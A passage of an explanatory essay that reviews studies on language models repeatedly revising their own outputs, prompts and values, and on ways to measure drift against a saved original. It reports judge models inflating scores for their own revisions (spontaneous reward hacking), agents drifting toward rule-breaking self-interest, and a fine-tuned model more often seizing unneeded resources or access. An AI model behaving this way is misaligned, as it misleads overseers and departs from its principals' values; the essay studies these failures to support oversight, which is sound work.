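Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *Constitutional AI* to make training examples for a less harmful assistant. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. When told to remove the harmful content, it writes a new answer that advises against the hack. The same steps can then be repeated on the new answer. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles to guide the criticism, drew one at random for each revision, and collected four revisions per prompt.

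Bai and colleagues scored the versions with separate models trained on human judgments. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. They caution that these scores become less reliable at high values, and they judged that the first revision removed most of the harm. All 16 principles concerned harm, so nothing in the revision process protected the answer's other qualities.

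The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful anyway, and large models did almost as well when they skipped the criticism. This complicates checking the process, because an inspector could find the stated reason for each change sound even though it had little to do with the change.

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues applied the loop to seven tasks, from writing dialogue to solving math problems. The model receives its earlier versions and comments, and it stops after four rounds, or sooner if its own feedback calls for no more changes. When the task was to make programs run faster, the first revision raised the average success rate from 22.0 to 27.0 percent, while the second and third raised it only to 27.9 and 28.8 percent.

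Self-revision improved math answers almost not at all. ChatGPT solved about 75 percent of the problems on its first attempt, but it responded "everything looks good" 94 percent of the time when giving itself feedback, so it probably approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, revision raised accuracy by more than five percentage points.

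### A changing text and a fixed reviser

Repeated self-revision resembles value extrapolation because each version improves on the last by the reviser's own standards, without requiring the original author's approval. But the model is usually revising a text, not a set of values, and it can often check that text against something external. Whether a program runs or a math answer is correct doesn't depend on the original author's preferences.

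The reviser also stays the same, because the model isn't retrained between rounds and only the text it reads changes. In value extrapolation the reviser changes too, as Gandhi did with each pill. Experiments in which models edit their own standing instructions come closer to that. Drift in the simpler loop is therefore a bad sign for value extrapolation, which can go wrong in all the same ways and also through changes in the reviser. Stability in the loop is less reassuring, because it may depend on having the same reviser in every round.

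### Twelve turns

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested four models on 50 tasks in each of three areas (scientific ideas, programming and mathematics), with 12 turns per task. After the first turn, a model was no longer given the original task, only its own last answer and a short instruction, such as to improve the answer or make it more surprising.

They used an *embedding* of each answer, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and can be treated as an arrow. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. *Drift from origin* is the distance from the current answer to the first, and *volatility* is the distance from the current answer to the previous one.

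The distance between neighboring answers can be small even when the latest answer is far from the first. When Llama 3.1 8B had to make its scientific ideas more novel, the average distance between neighboring answers was 0.155 at the second turn and about 0.03 at each of the last six. By the end, its ideas were still 0.384 from where they began, and that was the smallest drift of the four models. Claude Sonnet 4 ended at 0.734.

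In one run, Claude began with the keyword "ocean currents" and proposed swarms of tiny sensors that would map currents by following them. By turn 3 it was proposing quantum-entangled organisms that sense the past and the future. At turn 10 it described the ocean as a deleted browser history, and at turn 12 as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A Gemini model rated every version from 1 to 10. By turn 3, originality had risen from 6 to 9 and feasibility had fallen from 5 to 1. Neither score changed after that, although the idea kept changing. The original task was to produce an idea that was both original and feasible, but the repeated instruction was only about novelty.

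Answers can also get worse while staying close to where they started. In both programming and math, the meaning of the answers changed relatively little, but the programs got worse. The better models' pass rates often fell from their peak on the first turn to nearly zero by the fourth, and some programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. In math, by contrast, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9 to 40.5 percent over the 12 turns, and the most useful instruction was to elaborate on each step.

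One math problem linked two whole numbers whenever they added up to a perfect square. It asked, in effect, how many numbers, counting up from 1, are needed before they all form one connected group. The answer is 14. Claude first said 15, corrected this to 14 at turn 3, and kept that answer until turn 6. It then went back to 15 for the last six turns, so the wrong answer was more stable than the right one.

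### Answers that change while the average stays put

In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models answer two sets of questions, both in their own words and by choosing from a list. The models then reviewed their previous answers up to five times, with the question repeated in every round. The researchers counted how often answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, rather than measuring the distance between texts. When models answered in their own words, the early changes were often corrections, but harmful changes became more common in later rounds, which the researchers attribute to "semantic drift". Multiple-choice answers changed less in either direction.

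The overall effect was small. With the plainest prompt, the six models' average accuracy on a set of short factual questions went from 73.3 to 72.6 percent over five revisions in the open format, and from 57.5 to 61.9 percent in the multiple-choice format. These averages are weak evidence that later revisions do harm, but some models changed more than the average. In the open format, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81 to 68 percent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 81 to 84. Individual answers also changed, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

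One of the questions asks which church all Mexicans belong to, and the right answer is that there isn't one. In the multiple-choice format, Llama first picked a wrong option, then switched to another wrong one and kept it for four rounds. It chose the right answer in the fifth and last round. If the researchers had stopped once the answer held steady for three rounds, they would have recorded a wrong answer. The same rule would have stopped Claude at the right answer in its math problem.

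### Texts that settle down

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a text eventually stops changing when a model revises it repeatedly. GPT-5.5 revised the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. Its instructions were to make the writing clearer and more concise, preserve every claim, and leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as possible.

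Wu and colleagues measured the size of each revision as the *edit distance* (the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one version into the next) divided by the length of the longer version. They first used a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's choice of words. The average change was 5.9 percent in the first revision and 0.03 percent in the tenth. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

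With the ordinary, more random setting, the average change after t earlier revisions closely followed this curve:

change = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

The first part shrinks by about 60 percent each round, but the second part never shrinks, so the model keeps changing about 0.7 percent of the text per round. The text stays roughly the same if these changes keep reversing one another, but a hundred rounds could alter most of it if they accumulate. Wu and colleagues treat a text as settled once two rounds in a row each change less than 2 percent of it and alter the word count by less than 3 percent, so their check measures only the change from one round to the next.

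Wu and colleagues say much less about how far the revisions move from the original. They plot how close each version is to the final one, which must reach 100 percent whatever the final version contains. Their comparison with the original comes mainly from a Gemini model that judged the first, second and last versions of ten abstracts. It rated the last version best all ten times and gave every version full marks for technical fidelity. Wu and colleagues did not ask the scientists who wrote the abstracts, and they accept that human experts would provide stronger evidence.

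The three studies therefore answer different questions about drift:

| Study | What the model sees in each round | Comparison with the previous version | Comparison with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javaji and colleagues | Its last answer and a short instruction | Distance in meaning | Distance in meaning |
| Rahmani and colleagues | The question and its earlier answers | Changes between right and wrong | Change in accuracy |
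| Wu and colleagues | The paper's title and the latest abstract | Edit distance | A model's ratings of ten abstracts |

When a language model revises a text repeatedly, the result can depend more on the instruction than on the original text. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a small model to make its writing less toxic. Its output became stable after about six rounds on average. They also checked the model's internal activity for signs of toxicity, and found that it settled in the non-toxic direction under moral instructions and in the toxic direction under immoral ones. When they inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral sequence, the internal signs of toxicity rose immediately.

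Even when revision makes a model's answers more moral, the improvement may be shallow. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that models asked to correct toxic text tend to add to it without detecting the immoral statements already there.

Suppose V0 writes, "I want to look after my mother at home, keep the farm going, and never take money from the mining company." A model revises this for clarity and coherence, and after two rounds it reads, "I want to care for my family, protect our land and act with integrity." The new sentence reads smoothly and the model makes no further changes, but the sentence no longer mentions refusing the mining company's money.

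### A judge who has read the earlier drafts

When a model gives its own revisions rising scores, the text may be getting better or may only suit the model more. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's scores with people's grades for the same texts to tell which. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds while another scored them and suggested improvements. Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities graded the essays by the same criteria. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

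The model and the people gave the original essays similar scores. As the rounds went on, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. If the researchers had relied on the model's scores, they would have concluded that the essays were still getting better.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap didn't arise just because the author and judge were the same model. The gap became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. In value extrapolation, V20 shares nearly all of V19's history, so its approval of V19's latest change is especially weak evidence.

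GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and both models are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. But newer models are still sensitive to information about earlier rounds. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave it a previous score, which was a random number below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

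In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the judge became too generous, whereas here a poor earlier score made the judges too harsh. In both cases, the judges weren't assessing the text on its own merits. In a further test on real classification data, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that showing a wrong earlier label prevented 48 percent of the corrections the model would otherwise have made. Telling the judges to disregard the earlier scores didn't remove the effect on their ratings, so it is safer not to show a judge what previous judges decided.

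Adding more model judges may not help much. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of another model's behavior tend to agree with that model's description of itself, while human ratings don't. If an extrapolated V20 describes itself as faithful to V0, a panel of models might therefore agree with that description for reasons that people wouldn't share.

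A high score from the reviser doesn't prove bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a model may rate its own writing above other models' because its writing is better. Telling bias apart from better writing requires an outside measure of quality, such as human scores. For V0's values, the nearest equivalent is probably V0's answers, recorded before the revision starts.

### Comparing with the original

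Researchers can measure loss directly when a text isn't supposed to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of edits that should restore the original document, such as splitting a nonprofit's accounts into separate files by category and then merging them again. After ten pairs, the three best models, among the strongest available in the spring of 2026, had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 96.8 percent after the first pair and 80.9 percent after the tenth.

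GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one pair of edits, at 91.5 and 91.1 percent, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1 percent. A short trial of a value extrapolation could likewise fail to show how far it would drift over a longer run.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document because general measures of similarity missed too much. Even GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, agreed only moderately with the specialized scores. In one of their examples, 200 grams of butter in a recipe becomes 800. If the recipe is 1,500 characters long, that is an edit distance of 0.07 percent, far below the 2 percent limit that Wu and colleagues use to decide that a text has settled. Changing "never" to "rarely" in a statement of someone's values could be just as hard to notice.

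A checker could adapt this method before starting an extrapolation. The model would turn V0's statement of values into a list of rules, then turn the rules back into a statement, and repeat this several times. None of these steps is meant to develop V0's values, so anything missing at the end is an editing error. If the model drops the mining company from the statement during this test, it isn't ready to revise V0's values over forty stages.

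In these studies, the useful number of rounds varied by task. The first one or two revisions often brought most of the benefit, but some of the math problems needed many more. Where there is a test, such as whether a program runs, Javaji and colleagues suggest stopping or starting again if the model hasn't passed it within the first few turns. There is no such test for values, so it makes sense to take only a few steps before consulting V0, and to stop earlier if a concern disappears without an argument against it. It also helps to save every version, since the last may not be the best. Claude had the right answer to the math problem at turn 6, and a saved copy would have preserved it.

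The checker should show V0 the latest statement and also ask about particular choices. Suppose the mining company offers to pay for a nurse so that V0's mother can stay at home. The original statement rules this out, while the revised one seems to allow it. After thinking about the nurse, V0 may decide that the old rule was too strict. But V0 has to make that decision, because the model dropped the rule only to make the sentence read better.

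## Values measured as language models rewrite their instructions or are trained

A model that polishes a statement of V0's values changes only the statement. Researchers have also let models rewrite their own instructions, and have tracked models' stances during training. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models tools to rewrite their own *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation.

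### Starting from an empty prompt

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model read the current version, drafted a new one, and held test conversations with a copy of itself that followed the draft. It then committed the draft as the next version, discarded it, or ended the run by declaring that no further change was worthwhile. Runs normally had a limit of 20 versions.

Stroganov ran each model three times in each of three modes, for 54 runs in total. In freedom mode, the model had no assigned goal and could stop immediately. In happiness mode, it had to make itself happier, and in improvement mode, it had to make itself better by its own definition of "better". The models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

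| Model | Runs it chose to end (of 9) | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o stopped in 11 percent of its runs. Stroganov let one of its unstopped runs continue past the limit, and it was still going at version 101. Stopping also varied by mode, with models ending 15 of the 18 freedom runs, 9 of the happiness runs and 7 of the improvement runs. These rates are rough because each condition had only three runs.

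Rejecting drafts is a check on one draft at a time, and a model that rejects only 4 percent of them barely applies it. But Gemini rejected 44 percent and still rarely stopped. In one happiness run, it kept inventing new personas and explaining what was wrong with the previous one. It replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because managing a garden felt like a burden. Soon afterward it switched to the Weaver, and then back to the Gardener because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. Gemini described every change as an improvement but returned to an earlier persona, much as Francene paid for each move between cities and ended up where she started.

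The revising model reads the current prompt and a note from the previous round, but its task instructions stay the same, so it probably changes less each round than Gandhi did with each pill.

### The same values in different words

Stroganov measured how much the wording changed between consecutive versions by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either. GPT-4o's median score was between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on the mode. Two prompts with 100 distinct words each, 70 of them shared, would score 70/130, or 0.54. About 30 percent of the words in GPT-4o's improvement prompts were new each time, though in its longest run the prompts mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words.

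Many of these changes were cosmetic. GPT-4o described its fiftieth version as a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly changed labels, such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and kept the same eight sections. Grok's improvement prompts, by contrast, soon barely changed between revisions. In one revision, it added only the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result a genuine step forward.

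Stroganov tested whether values survived the rewording by having a language model split the first and last prompts of each run into single statements and name the value in each. Stroganov then sorted the names into 21 groups. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were already present in the first versions. GPT-4o rarely used the words "honest" or "truth", but "be accurate and transparent" also counted as honesty, so the value could persist under new wording.

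Whether this is real persistence depends on how broad the groups are. For example, someone who values honesty may mean that a friend should tell them if their novel is bad, and "be accurate and transparent" doesn't clearly require that.

A narrower count, based on keywords, found more change. In 22 of the 54 runs, the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared between one version and the next. Sometimes this happened as the model shortened its prompt. In one happiness run, Sonnet went from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." That version doesn't explicitly mention helpfulness or uncertainty, though "thinking together" may imply some helpfulness. Counting keywords can show a loss when the model has only switched to a synonym, but using the broad groups can miss a real loss.

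Both ways of counting could also miss a change in whom the values are for, because an assistant could keep listing curiosity and honesty but stop mentioning the people it is supposed to assist. On average, 99 percent of a model's improvement prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31 percent of its happiness prompts. Early in happiness mode, GPT-4o wrote that, as an AI, it doesn't experience emotions in the human sense, but one of its final prompts begins, "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy".

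A bare model, with no prompt, still has the habits its developers trained into it, so it serves as stage 0. Stroganov asked five of the bare models to describe their values and compared the answers with the final prompts they had written. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own description than to the other models', which suggests that the models were mostly writing down values they already had.

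The margins were small, from 0.03 for Grok to 0.17 for GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison used only 14 kinds of value, and a typical bare model mentioned 11 to 13 of them, so the models looked much alike from the start. The comparison is also a lenient test of faithfulness, because a person who has dropped half of their concerns may still resemble their younger self more than they resemble a stranger.

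### Two judges for each revision

Stroganov also ran a blind audit of the improvement runs, the only part of the study that measures how the models behave. The audit covered 58 revisions by five models. For each revision, Stroganov took one or two questions the model had used to test the revision and had the model answer them again, once under the older prompt and once under the newer. A judge that wasn't told which answer was which chose the better one, then chose again with the order reversed. If the verdict changed with the order, Stroganov recorded no reliable difference.

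The same model acted as judge in two forms. One followed the older of the two prompts, which made it a local judge. The other had no self-written prompt, which made it an anchored judge, because it was the model as it had been at stage 0. The local judge gave these verdicts in 76 comparisons:

| Model | Newer version better | Older version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
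| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's constant rewriting made no difference the judge could reliably detect. GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse more often than better, and the judge often preferred the older version's shorter, more focused answers. The Claude models did best, but most of their wins came from the first revision, which replaced an empty prompt. They made few later changes, which account for only six comparisons, with two wins, two losses and two ties. Across the five models, a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

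The local judge and the stage 0 judge gave the same verdict in 51 of the 60 comparisons (85 percent) where the older prompt wasn't empty. In the other 16, both judges had an empty prompt and were therefore identical, so their agreement in 15 of them (about 94 percent) shows how consistent the stage 0 judge is with itself and adds no independent support. With so few comparisons, the gap between the two rates could easily be chance.

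This is some evidence that the new prompts hadn't greatly changed the models' standards for a good answer. If they had, the local judge would have approved of changes that the bare model disliked, as happens in self-ratification. However, the local judge found no reliable difference in 40 of the 60 comparisons, so at least 31 of the 51 agreements were on ties, and two judges can agree on a tie without having the same standards. The judges also shared any blind spots left by the model's training, and they chose the answer that better served the request, which may not be the one closer to the original values.

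The audit also leaves out the comparison that matters most for drift, between a late version and an early one. The bare model judged each version only against its neighbor. Suppose each revision makes a model's answers one point more flattering, and a judge can detect only differences of five points or more. The judge would call every neighboring pair a tie, but after 95 revisions the answers would differ by 95 points. GPT-4o's 20 ties could therefore mean that its answers never changed or that they changed slowly. Having the bare model compare answers from versions 1 and 96 would help settle this and would take no more work than any other comparison in the audit.

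### What models write and what they do

Apart from the audit, Stroganov measured the text of the prompts, not the behavior of models following them, and acknowledges that stable wording doesn't guarantee stable behavior. Other research suggests this limit matters. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a model's answers about itself were a worse guide to its behavior than other models' answers about themselves, scoring 0.24 compared with 0.35. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with human ratings. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found several traits for which higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behavior.

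A model reads its system prompt as an instruction as well as a self-description. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) showed in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* that a short statement of values can change what an AI agent does. Their agents improved a program over 15 sessions and reread their statement at the start of each. Some statements favored bold changes, and others favored proven methods. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every bold agent ended up with a more flexible search, while every cautious agent kept to a simpler one.

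In a follow-up on the same problem, Liang and colleagues let the agents rewrite their statements of values in every session. This is closer to Gandhi's situation than Stroganov's experiment was, because each agent uses its revised values to make the next revision. With fixed values, the bold agents had outscored the cautious ones by about 60,000 points on average, with scores around 550,000. When the agents could revise their values, the gap shrank to about 20,000, as the bold agents did worse and the cautious ones did better. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements tended to grow to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task.

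So an agent's starting values came to matter less, at least for its score. That may be fine for agents solving the same problem, but it would be a bad sign in value extrapolation, which shouldn't make very different people alike just because they went through the same process. Agents can reach similar scores in different ways, though, so the scores alone don't show that their values converged.

Restoring an old statement may not undo the damage from a bad revision. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that made it decisive and brief. The agent stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then Tallam restored the careful description. A judge model's score for how strongly the agent showed the decisive character rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so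 about two thirds of the change remained.

This test used only five tasks. In a larger pilot, Tallam measured the distance between answers without a judge model, and the answers after restoration were still far from the originals. But the pilot had no condition that restored the description and also removed the memories, so Tallam can't say whether the memories preserved the new character or whether any extra text would have changed the answers. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) gives another reason to watch an agent's memory. It describes agents that drift from following rules toward self-interest as they accumulate experiences in which breaking the rules benefited them. An anchor for such an agent should therefore include everything that affects its behavior, not just its statement of values.

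### Stances during training

Training, unlike rewriting a prompt, changes the model itself. Developers can save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, at any point during training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used checkpoints to find out when models acquire their values. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92 percent agreement with GPT-4o's classifications.

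The measure of drift is the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints. It doesn't rely on the model to describe its own values, but it is still based on what the model says about public issues, and a model that defends honesty in an answer might not be honest when doing a task.

Bhatia and colleagues trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families in two phases. The first phase, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains a model to imitate example answers. It set most of the models' stances, often very early. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. When the model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic collection, neutrality hardly changed and support rose by 0.15.

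The training data probably explain the difference. About 72 percent of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Developers use both collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the models picked up opinions that nobody intended to teach.

In the second phase, *preference training*, the model is trained on pairs of answers and learns to favor the preferred one. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods with two standard collections of pairs and concluded that this phase does little to change a model's values. Their results on abortion fit that conclusion, as no stance moved by more than 0.13 with one of the collections. But on climate change, one method raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration in the first phase.

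They suspected the changes were small because of the pairs, whose preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mostly in style. To test this, they created pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

The result depended on the training method. With direct preference optimization (DPO), support on immigration rose by 0.53 when supporting answers were preferred, but the model moved only partway toward opposition when opposing answers were preferred. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), support changed by 0.00 in the first case and −0.02 in the second. PPO tries to maximize:

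reward − β × distance from the reference model

The reference model is a saved copy from the end of the first phase. The distance is a standard measure of how much two models' probabilities for possible answers differ, and β sets how heavily the distance counts. When Bhatia and colleagues raised β, the stances stayed closer to the reference model's, and lowering it let them move further.

This builds an anchored check into training, because the penalty always uses the same saved copy of the model as its reference. But it preserves whatever values that copy has. Here it preserved stances the model had just learned from WildChat or Alpaca, which may not be the ones its developers wanted to keep.

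Drift can also be small without an anchor. The third method, SimPO, uses no reference model, yet it raised support on immigration by only 0.15 in the test where DPO raised it by 0.53. SimPO changes the model little once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one.

### A saved copy as the judge

Comparing a model with a saved copy also requires the right test conditions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that asking a model whether it has drifted is no use, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the answer. Kaplan instead puts the same questions to the changed model and to a fixed reference copy, and asks each model every question twice to measure how much answers differ by chance. On questions about self-interest, two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by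 about 3 percentage points.

Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice, since even harmless training can change a model. Test questions gave both models chances to gain resources or access they didn't need. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model declined these chances about 1 point less often than the copy if it reasoned before answering, a difference too small to detect. With reasoning switched off, it declined 30 points less often.

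A checker who tested only the reasoning model would have missed nearly all of the drift. People may also answer differently when they have time to reflect, so a check on V20 should include some decisions made in a hurry.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studies agents that update themselves. It freezes the agent's state after each update and tests a read-only copy, so the test can't affect the agent's development. It also follows an agent that does the same tasks without updating, to show which changes would have happened anyway. The study measures performance, but the same design would work for values. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures drift from the initial model in each round and stops when the drift passes a limit, although its system revises answers to tasks rather than its own values.

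These experiments cover fairly short sequences of changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, points out that a guarantee about one version must be rechecked once that version has revised the process that chooses its successors. It lists as an open question how well goals and safeguards hold up over longer sequences.

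If V0 is a saved model, a checker can show it V40's values and ask it to evaluate them. The saved copy has not been exposed to the arguments or changes in between, whereas a person can't be restored to an earlier state. If a long explanation starts to change the copy's answers, the checker can discard it and load another, or give a hundred copies the same arguments in different orders.

The Russian's wife could do none of this. She had only a promise and her memory of her husband as a young man, and his later experiences would have influenced his own account of what he used to think. If he had written down his ideals when he was young, she could have reread them, but she couldn't have asked his younger self about the moneylender.

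A saved copy keeps V0's ignorance and prejudices, and someone has to keep it available. Stroganov left Gemini out of the audit because its base model was no longer being served. For a human V0, the saved copy would be a model of the person, and it could be wrong about what that person would say. The best time to check it is before the extrapolation starts, while V0 can still answer the same questions and point out mistakes.
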